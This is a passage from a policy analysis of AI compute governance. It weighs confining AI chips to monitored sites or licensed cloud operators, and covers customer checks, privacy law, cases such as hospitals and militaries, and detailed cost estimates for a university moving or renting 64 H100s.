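Aarne and Petrie argue that frontier developers can use their stronger models to build defences. This argument is much more convincing for some dangers than for others. A strong model might find a software flaw before attackers do, and a company can send out a fix within days. Vaccines take longer to make and distribute. If a hidden cluster produced an uncontrollable superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues fear, a more capable model elsewhere might not help at all.

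A government trying to preserve a lead over China can therefore reasonably concentrate on new chips. If it wants to prevent anyone from reaching a particular capability, it also has to consider old chips, because every year they come closer to being enough to reach it.

That second government would also have to keep lowering its limit on unmonitored clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of the system do. At threefold progress a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years. An authority that is safe today because it can find every site with 10,000 H100s would need to find sites with 1,000 in two years, and sites with 100 two years after that. At sixfold progress, each step would take about 15 months. Confinement would leave fewer old chips to look for when the limit became very low, but it would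 not stop the limit from having to fall.

Old chips are also likely to spread out. Performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so in three years a new chip should do about four times as much work for the same electricity. A large data center that is short of power would have good reason to replace its H100s long before they failed. It would probably sell them, and many of the buyers could be much smaller. Chips that inspectors could once have counted in one building might then be spread across hundreds, in clusters too small for satellites to find. Even a government that exempted old chips from confinement would therefore have reason to record who bought them.

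## What would happen to owners and users if access became a service?

Most AI computing power is already in very large data centers, whose owners would mainly face extra security and paperwork. Confinement would matter much more to organisations with tens or hundreds of chips in their own buildings. They would have to admit inspectors, use their chips over a network or give them up.

### Who runs their own chips

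Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29%, or about 6 million H100-equivalents, includes smaller cloud companies and Chinese technology firms, so universities, hospitals and manufacturers must own much less than that. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, reported in *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (Fernandez, 2026), cloud and other shared systems took more than 86% of AI infrastructure spending that quarter, leaving at most $12 billion for everything else.

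Counting organisations instead of chips gives a different result. Dubie describes a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data center research group, in which companies ran 44% of their computing workloads in their own data centers and 46% at outside ones. Techstrong IT adds that the remaining 10% ran in server rooms and cabinets. These figures cover all computing, but organisations often run AI inference on their own premises too. In Uptime Institute's *AI Infrastructure Survey 2025* (2025), the most common place to host it was a central on-premise data center (46%), followed by colocation (34%), in which owners put their servers in someone else's building. Both results can be true if many organisations own a few chips each.

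Half of the Uptime respondents gave wanting to use infrastructure they already had as a reason, and 46% cited data sovereignty, meaning control over where data is and whose laws apply to it. The consultancy Deloitte says an organisation with steady demand for inference can run it on its own machines at a predictable cost.

Some owners publish the size of their clusters. Princeton University announced one of 300 H100s in 2024, and the drug developer Recursion completed one of 504 the same year. Both clusters are small enough that the MIRI draft would require them to be moved. In 2025 Eli Lilly announced a cluster of 1,016 newer Nvidia chips, equal to more than 2,000 H100s. The draft does not specify what should happen to clusters in that size range. Hospitals, banks and militaries publish much less. Start-ups mostly rent, and very few individuals own more than one or two chips of this class.

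### Four options for an owner

The table shows what the university with 64 H100s would keep under each option.

| | Declare the site | Move the servers to a host | Sell and rent | Keep only 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept for 16 |
| Control of software | Mostly kept, but the university may have to record or fix versions | Shared with the host | Whatever the provider allows | Kept |
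| Scheduling | Kept, apart from inspections | Kept if nobody else uses the servers | Depends on the contract and on demand | Kept |
| Resale | With notice and approval | With notice and approval | Already sold | Possible, though officials may monitor the sale |
| Offline operation | Possible | Lost, except for staff who travel to the site | Lost | Kept |

Declaring the site would change daily work the least. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests two checks for exported chips that could also spare small sites some visits. An auditor could direct a live video tour, or officials could pick a chip at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby embassy or trade office. A video tour is easier to fake than a visit. The request to send in a chip is harder to evade but more disruptive, because removing one H100 usually means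 shutting down a server that holds seven others.

An owner who moves the servers loses physical access to them. For most research this is only an inconvenience. Sending 100 terabytes of data to the new site would take about nine days at one gigabit per second, or less than a day at ten. A site 300 kilometres away would add at least three milliseconds to each reply. A chatbot user would never notice that delay, but a manufacturer that uses AI to control machinery might, and would certainly notice a failed connection. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates batch analysis as the easiest kind of work to relocate and training as the hardest, because in training the chips must exchange data so quickly. But an owner who moves a whole cluster also moves its fast links, so in this case real-time inference is probably harder to relocate than training.

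Selling its chips and renting access gives the university newer chips and lets it use more of them in a busy month. It also leaves the university with no chips of its own to use if the provider raises its prices or closes its account.

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run DeepSeek-V3, whose 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An organisation that keeps 16 chips and only runs finished models might therefore manage well. But the MIRI draft bans splitting clusters, so the university might need permission to keep 16 chips and send the other 48 away.

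### What a licensed operator would have to do

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. The cloud companies would secure their data centers, keep records, verify some of what customers told them and cut off customers who broke the rules.

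Heim and colleagues had in mind frontier developers, who use tens of thousands of chips, and meant to leave smaller customers alone. Their argument that the effects on privacy and competition would be modest relied on that narrow scope. It does not apply to a confinement rule that starts above 16 chips, which would extend the same duties to a great many laboratories and ordinary businesses.

**Customer checks.** An operator would ask for a customer's legal name, owners, senior staff and intended use, and compare them with government blacklists. Avellar and Grunewald would also have auditors compare the declared use with the customer's line of business. A small biology laboratory that suddenly wanted a very large amount of computing power would have to explain why. They rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a capable adversary can set up a company with a plausible business. They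 add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons design, may not need exceptional amounts of computation.

**Usage records.** Operators already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they need the figures for billing. Services that run finished models keep even finer records. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the major providers it examined count the tokens that go in and out with every request. Avellar and Grunewald would turn such records into a report, twice a year, of each customer's total computation:

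- Total computation = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × active time × number of chips

If the university's 64 H100s were busy 60% of the time for half a year, the total would be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the speeds assumed earlier. This is below the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban but 60 times its threshold for approval. The total could be the same whether the university ran one large job that needed approval or hundreds of small ones that did not, so it only sets an upper limit on the size of any single job.

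**Reports of large jobs.** A report every six months would also come too late to stop a run that takes days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a faster method, in which the operator counts chip-hours and issues a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of a threshold. This suits the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but works badly at the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, because 64 busy H100s would reach half of that in about 22 hours. The university would trigger a warning nearly every day with ordinary work. The operator would need to know about individual jobs, so customers would probably have to declare them.

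**Refusal of service.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require operators to log all use under a verified identity and deny unverified customers access above a threshold. Heim and colleagues think operators can easily close an account. They also suggest milder steps, such as pausing one job or reducing a customer's share of chips until the customer answers questions. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because the operator would have to know which model the customer is running.

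A customer could get around most of these duties by splitting its work among several operators. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. This would make evasion harder, but it would also reveal a laboratory's use of computing power to the whole industry.

### What an operator can see

Heim and colleagues distinguish several levels of information, based on interviews with six providers and published privacy policies. Operators have customers' identities and bills. They also measure power use and network traffic between servers, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Operators do not normally inspect customers' code or data.

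Heim and colleagues cite a study that used measurements from chips to tell apart ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. They warn that laboratory results may not hold in a commercial data center, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error sends a customer's name to a regulator. Detailed measurements might also reveal something about the data being processed.

Customers can encrypt their stored code and data and keep the key, but a chip normally has to decrypt data to work on it. The H100's confidential computing feature does this inside a protected part of the hardware. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that Amazon and Microsoft offer versions meant to stop even their own staff from reading a customer's data. The operator can still see who the customer is, how many chips are working and when. For example, it could see that a hospital had used eight chips all night,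 even if it could not read the patient scans they processed.

This protection is weakest against somebody who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with confidential computing features, using a device that cost less than $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips relies on such processors. A data center's operator has physical access to the servers, so customers would still have to trust it to some extent.

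Encryption also makes the operator's task harder, because an operator cannot judge the purpose of a job it cannot read. The secure on-chip checks that O'Gara and colleagues describe could eventually help, but Heim and colleagues thought these checks needed more development. Until they work, a government has to choose between operators that know very little about the jobs they run and operators that read their customers' data.

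US law may limit that choice. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy, so forcing a cloud company to hand over the contents could be an unconstitutional search. Forcing it to write decryption software could violate its right to free speech. Lu expects courts to accept a duty to file factual reports of who used how much computation, but to be more sceptical of a duty to guess whether a customer's model could be used for harm. Nobody has tested these arguments against such a rule. The closest dispute, in which the FBI wanted Apple to unlock an attacker's iPhone in 2016, ended without a final ruling because the FBI got into the phone another way.

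### Three hard cases

**Some hospitals may be unable to send patient data to an outside data center.** US health privacy law lets hospitals use outside cloud companies that accept certain duties. But a hospital may have promised its patients, or a research partner, that the records will stay on site, and some countries have stricter laws. Encryption may not help, because the encrypted records would still leave the site.

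Suppose this hospital has 24 H100s. If it mostly runs finished models, the easiest solution is to give up one server and keep 16 chips, assuming the authority allows it. If it needs all 24, it should be able to declare its site. Inspectors could count the chips and meter the building's electricity, which would reveal almost nothing about patients. Heim and colleagues cite a precedent in the European Union, which requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, though this hospital's chips would draw only about 24 kilowatts.

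Re-running sample jobs is harder because the inspectors would need the patients' data. They could bring their own server, run the check in the building under the hospital's supervision, and leave the server's storage behind. That would be a lot of work to check 24 chips. An authority might reasonably settle for the inventory and the meter, since 24 H100s would need about 16 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

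A military facility whose network has no outside connection could not use remote access, but a licensed operator could still run the data center on site. American cloud companies already operate disconnected data centers for classified government work. The government would have to vet the operator's staff, as it does for other contractors.

Foreign inspection is the main difficulty. A government that only wants to stop smuggling can exempt its own armed forces, but a treaty against dangerous training has to cover military chips because a banned run could take place on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model called managed access. The host may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens before inspectors enter, but must make every reasonable effort to address their concerns in another way. Inspectors might count shrouded racks, control the cables between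 them and measure their power use without learning what the software does. These checks could rule out a very large training run but could not show what a smaller group of chips was for, so rival governments would have to tolerate some doubt or insist that the chips stay off.

Many computer scientists, including those who write faster routines for AI chips, can work remotely without much loss. Remote access may suit university groups less well if they change drivers or firmware, or deliberately make hardware fail to see how a system recovers. Cloud companies generally keep control of firmware, partly to protect the next customer. Public facilities can allow more control. For example, Chameleon, a research platform funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers take over whole machines remotely and replace the operating system, but usually not the firmware.

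The group's work also conflicts with monitoring, because people who rewrite drivers can falsify activity readings and make exact re-runs difficult. The best arrangement is probably to let the group use up to 16 chips as it likes and book time on a larger cluster for final tests. The operator could reserve that cluster for the group, disconnect it from other machines, monitor it from outside and reinstall trusted firmware afterwards. This would cover most experiments, but the group could no longer try an unusual idea on 64 chips without booking first.

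### Dependence on competitors

Many of the likely operators also build AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of companies' spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Epoch AI says Google divides its chips among its own AI lab, other internal uses and cloud customers. A start-up competing with Google's models could end up renting chips from Google, which would know how much computation the start-up used and could put its own researchers first when chips were scarce.

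Start-ups already accept this risk when they rent chips, but confinement would take away the alternative of buying a few hundred and running them independently. One remedy is for owners to keep title to their servers but house them with a colocation company such as Equinix or Digital Realty, which rents out space and power and does not develop competing AI models. A licence could also forbid operators from sharing compliance records with their own AI teams.

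Public facilities could especially help researchers, but there would have to be more of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Users of a public facility would also depend on the government that funds it, which may not suit a group that studies state surveillance.

### Surveillance and exclusion

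*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports criticism that customer checks for cloud companies conflict with privacy rules, and doubts whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. The objection is much stronger against reading customers' work than against counting their chip-hours. A law could limit routine reports to each customer's identity and chip-hours, require a warrant for anything more, and set a date for deleting the records. With these limits, operators would miss some misuse.

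Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their argument is strong for anyone who thinks superintelligence may be close. It does not support a rule against smuggling, because such a rule would create some of the same powers without preventing superintelligence.

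Refusal of service would also become more serious. Today a customer who loses a cloud account can buy a server. If the law let only a few licensed operators run large clusters, a shared blacklist could shut a researcher or company out of large-scale AI work entirely. Mistakes would be common, since many people share names and company records are often out of date. Operators would also have reason to refuse any customer who looked risky, because they would be penalized for wrongly approving a customer but lose little by wrongly refusing one.

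An appeal would have to be fast to be useful. The operator could be required to give the customer written reasons within days, and an independent body could be required to decide within weeks. The customer would have access to its stored data throughout. Operators could also have a duty to serve anyone who passed the checks, as many electricity companies do. Secret intelligence would remain a problem, because a customer cannot answer evidence it is not allowed to see. A judge or a security-cleared advocate could examine that evidence on the customer's behalf.

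### Loss of national control

A government whose hospitals and universities rent chips abroad depends on foreign law as well as on foreign companies. In July 2025, the American company Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Microsoft restored the services soon after Nayara sued in Delhi. The dispute did not involve AI chips, but a provider could cut off access to a remote cluster at least as easily.

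The United States accounted for about 75% of the world's spending on AI infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fernandez, so many foreign users would probably rely on data centers on American soil or run by American operators. Capacity's *Washington* (2026) reports that several governments are paying for national AI programmes to reduce such dependence. The article concerned the withdrawn US draft rule of March 2026, but a confinement scheme that favoured American operators would raise the same complaint about dependence.

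Site inspection would leave these governments with more control than operator licensing would. A country could keep its chips at a declared site on its own territory, under a domestic operator, and admit inspectors from an international body. If its relations with Washington broke down, its hospitals could keep using the chips. This independence would worry other treaty members, because the country could also expel the inspectors and start training AI models.

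## What would consolidation cost, and who would pay?

A company with a huge data center would pay very little per chip for inspections, whereas a university could pay more to house its servers elsewhere than it now spends running them. The total cost therefore depends mostly on how many chips are in small clusters.

### How much would have to move

As of December 2026, Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The average site can draw about 159 megawatts, roughly 11 times what 10,000 H100s need. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. Under the MIRI draft, nearly all of these sites could stay where they are if their operators could secure them.

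Some of the other 54% is in larger clusters. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts, but a site just under that size could power about 70,000 H100s, so it could keep its chips too.

There is much less data on the clusters that would have to move. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers about 500 systems, an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. It includes only systems that had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they began operating. By March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed about 2,000 H100s to qualify. Scher and colleagues fitted their curve of cluster sizes to this dataset. The data supports their claim that most chips are at large sites, but contains little information on how many recent clusters have 50 or 500 chips.

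Suppose there are 10,000 clusters like the university's, with 64 H100s each. Their 640,000 chips would be about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 and would need about 910 megawatts of data center capacity. New space would cost about $11 billion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities. A large government could afford that, but construction takes months or years. Under the staged schedule, small clusters would be moving by day 100, so most of them would need space that already exists.

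### Pricing the university's options

The university could keep its 64 H100s on campus under monitoring, move them to a hosting company, or sell them and rent. The comparison below covers three years and assumes that researchers use the chips 60% of the time.

H100 rental prices vary widely. In mid-October, the price in actual deals was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon's prepaid blocks cost $5.97 per H100-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The example uses $2.74 because customers were actually paying that price.

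Resale value is more of a guess. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) puts a new eight-chip server at $200,000 to $320,000, and the example assumes that a used one sells for $100,000, half the lower figure.

To estimate electricity use, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.03 to allow for processors, storage and networking. The university's 64 chips, rated at 700 watts each, could draw 64 × 700 watts × 2.03 ≈ 91 kilowatts. Epoch AI says that data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, so the example uses 70%, or about 64 kilowatts.

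| Item | Figure used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and reinstallation | $5,000 per server | Assumption |
| Transit insurance | 1% of $2 million | Assumption |
| Downtime | Two weeks of lost use at $2.74 per chip-hour | Assumed length; price from EconoTimes |
| Hosting space and cooling capacity | $250 per kilowatt per month | Assumption; the property company CBRE reported an average of about $184 for larger US customers in late 2024 |
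| Electricity | 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 40% for cooling and losses | Assumed price; overhead from Epoch AI |
| Technicians and repairs | $100,000 a year | Assumption |
| Monitoring equipment on campus | $50,000, plus $20,000 a year | Assumption |
| Inspections on campus | Four visits a year of 32 staff hours each, at $318 an hour | Assumed visits; the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate for 2025 |
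| Monitoring and inspections at the host | $10,000 a year | Assumed share of a cost split among many customers |

These assumptions give the following costs over three years, in thousands of dollars.

| | Stay with monitoring | Move to a host | Sell and rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 283 | 283 | In the rental price |
| Technicians and repairs | 300 | 300 | In the rental price |
| Hosting | 0 | 819 | In the rental price |
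| Monitoring and inspections | 232 | 30 | In the rental price |
| Transport, reinstallation and insurance | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Downtime | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Rental of about 1 million chip-hours | 0 | 0 | 2,765 |
| Sale of eight servers | 0 | 0 | −800 |
| **Total** | **815** | **1,527** | **1,965** |

Without any new rule, the university would spend about $583,000 on electricity, technicians and repairs. Monitoring on campus adds $232,000 to that, moving adds $944,000, and selling and renting adds about $1.4 million. The physical move, including downtime, accounts for only $95,000 of the cost of hosting. The main expense is renting space, which the university already has on campus.

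The comparison counts the basement as free, which favours staying if the university could put the room to good use. It also leaves out the servers' value after three years, which makes keeping them look more expensive than it is.

Cooling could also make it hard to find a host, which the totals do not reflect. H100 servers are usually air-cooled, but many new data halls are designed for liquid-cooled racks, so a host with plenty of spare power might still have no suitable place for them. Cooling efficiency matters less, since reducing the overhead from 40% to the 20% that Epoch AI assumes for the largest cloud companies would save the university only about $40,000 over three years.

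### What changes the result most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives totals in millions of dollars.

| Change | Stay | Move | Sell and rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 1.53 | 1.97 |
| An inspector on campus day and night | 7.85 | 1.53 | 1.97 |
| Rental at Amazon's $5.97 | 0.82 | 1.57 | 5.22 |
| Rental at $1.70 | 0.82 | 1.51 | 0.92 |
| Chips busy 20% of the time | 0.82 | 1.50 | 0.12 |
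| Hosting at twice the price | 0.82 | 2.35 | 1.97 |

Whether moving a cluster saves money depends mostly on how much inspection it needs. Staffing one post day and night would take five people working 1,500 hours each and cost $2.4 million a year, more than the servers cost. Staying is cheaper than moving only if inspectors spend less than about 870 hours a year on the cluster, a little over half of one inspector's time. The cost of round-the-clock inspection is the best financial argument for consolidation, but it applies only if occasional visits and cameras are not enough.

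If the university's chips are busy less than about 35% of the time, selling them and renting is the cheapest option. The university would use about 28,000 chip-hours a month. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, says buying makes sense only for customers who need more than 10,000 a month for several years.

Large sites are far cheaper to inspect per chip. Ten inspectors could staff two posts at Colossus 2 around the clock for about $4.8 million a year, or a little over $3 per H100-equivalent. Four visits a year to the university would cost $636 per chip. Putting ten inspectors at each of Epoch AI's 99 sites would cost about $470 million a year. Those sites cost roughly $600 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's cost model, so the inspectors would cost less than 0.1% of that each year. Inspecting the 10,000 small clusters would cost about $410 million a year, even with only four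 visits each.

### When an old chip is not worth moving

An old chip is worth moving only if its future work is worth more than moving and hosting it would cost. On the assumptions above, a hosted H100 costs about $1.42 per hour of use, well below the $2.74 rental price.

The margin is smaller for the older A100. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists one provider's A100s at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour. Hosting a university's own A100s would cost about $0.95 per hour of use, because they draw less power. The saving of about $0.40 an hour would repay the cost of moving 64 A100s in roughly six months.

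The V100, Nvidia's main AI chip between 2019 and 2021, would probably not be worth moving. Hosting one would cost about $0.80 per hour of use. A V100 is about an eighth as fast as an H100, so if rents were proportional to speed, an hour on one would be worth $0.35, and the owner would lose money even if the move were free. The rule could still apply to a university with a cluster of 64 V100s. The cluster would be only half as fast as the MIRI limit, but the 32-gigabyte version of the chip has enough memory to put it over.

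A government would do better to pay for destroying chips like these under supervision than for moving them. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for broken chips, which governments could buy at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. A government could offer each owner the cost of moving a chip or its market value, whichever is lower. Owners could still move hardware they particularly needed, but taxpayers would not spend $10,000 moving a server worth $2,000.

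The age at which it makes sense to retire a chip is hard to predict, because rents can rise as well as fall. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, shows H100 rents falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. But 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that they rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026, possibly because credit had tightened.

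Despite its age, the H100 rented for more per unit of computing than the newer B200 in September. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gives rents of $3.28 for an H100 and $6.75 for a B200, which has about 2.25 times the computing power. An H100's worth of computing on a B200 therefore cost about $3.00. The article attributes the demand for H100s to a shortage of new chips, so it could fade when supply improves.

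Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* offers a more lasting reason. It found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. People who run open-weight models can make good use of older chips. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has some interest in an active chip market, but its argument is plausible. A government that scrapped H100s today would destroy equipment that people still pay a lot to use.

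### Would licensing help the largest companies?

Five companies already own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and three of them take about two-thirds of spending on cloud infrastructure. The H100 rental market is more competitive than one would expect from those figures. EconoTimes reports advertised prices from 34 providers, and many smaller companies charge much less than Amazon.

Licensing could push out some of those companies. Suppose that security staff, audits and customer checks cost every licensed operator at least $2 million a year. To cover that minimum, an operator with 1,000 H100s in use 60% of the time would have to add about $0.38 to its hourly price per chip, while one with 100,000 would add less than half a cent. The smallest providers would suffer most. IntuitionLabs lists a price of $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai, a marketplace where many owners rent out their machines.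 Some of those owners might never qualify for a licence.

Losing cheap providers could cost users more than the inspections would. If the university had to pay Amazon's $5.97 instead of $2.74, its rental bill would rise by about $3.3 million over three years. Large customers negotiate discounts, so the real difference could be smaller. Even so, a licensing system could cost the government little and still make computing much more expensive for users.

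Competition authorities have already found that cloud customers rarely change providers. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the UK market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. The causes it identified included fees for taking data out and technical differences between clouds. France's competition authority had raised concerns in 2023 about these fees and about the free credits that large cloud providers give to start-ups.

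These findings cover cloud services in general, and some apply only weakly to rented chips. At about 8 cents a gigabyte, taking 100 terabytes out of a cloud would cost the university $8,000, or about 0.3% of a $2.8 million rental bill. The three largest cloud providers have also offered to waive such fees for customers who leave entirely. A team that rents bare H100s can usually run its software on another company's H100s with modest changes, but leaving is much harder if the team has built its work around one cloud's storage, security and management tools.

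Licensing would make the second problem worse by increasing demand for rented chips while reducing the number of providers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that providers had no H100s available at short notice in early 2026, and that the price of a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. If thousands of universities and companies had sold their servers that winter, many could not have rented replacements immediately.

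A government could limit the damage from consolidation by charging licence fees in proportion to an operator's size and giving small operators shared security and auditing services. It could also approve hosting companies that own no chips, so that chip owners would have more options than a few large clouds. But minimum security standards have some fixed cost, and a regulator that waived them for small operators would defeat the purpose of licensing.

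### Savings from sharing

Sharing could offset some of these costs, because a cluster that belongs to one group sits idle when the group has nothing to run. Ten groups that are busy at different times need fewer chips in total if they share a cluster.

Suppose the university's 64 chips are busy only 40% of the time. A shared facility could do the same work with 44 chips busy 58% of the time, and the university could sell the other 20. On the assumptions above, sharing would cost about as much as keeping all 64 chips on campus with monitoring, and less if the facility kept its chips busy more than 58% of the time.

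A university whose chips are already busy 60% of the time has less to gain from consolidation. Researchers also tend to want chips at the same times, such as the weeks before a major conference deadline. A facility shared by universities, hospitals and manufacturers would have steadier demand than one that served only AI researchers, but it would have to separate their data carefully.

Universities can already pool their chips without a confinement rule, and some do. The saving from pooling counts in favour of such a rule only if the rule overcomes what stops owners from sharing voluntarily, such as distrust or the effort of negotiating an agreement.

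### Dividing the bill

If owners paid for everything, the government would spend little, but owners would have a strong reason to hide their chips. Reporting its cluster could cost the university $944,000, and an authority would struggle to find 64 unreported H100s. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips, pay owners to store them at monitored sites or subsidise electricity, and they rate such programmes as very useful for bringing in clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Free electricity would cover only about 30% of the university's extra cost of moving.

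If the state paid the full extra cost, moving all 10,000 clusters would cost about $9.4 billion over three years. Monitoring them in place would cost about $2.3 billion. Full payment would encourage honest reporting, but it would also give owners less reason to retire old hardware or look for a cheap host.

Operators could pay through a levy on new AI equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at its 99 sites cost about $410 billion, so a 2.3% levy on new equipment of the same value would cover the move. The largest companies would pay most of the levy at first and would presumably pass some of it on to their customers. A levy would not punish small owners for reporting chips they had bought lawfully and, unlike a fixed licence cost, would not favour large operators.

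The purpose of the rule should also affect how much the state pays. If a government only needs to know that chips have not been smuggled, it could leave the university's cluster on campus and pay about $122,000 for three years of inspections. If a treaty requires someone to guard the chips at all times, guarding them on campus would cost about $7.2 million, so the state would save money by paying the university's $819,000 hosting bill instead.
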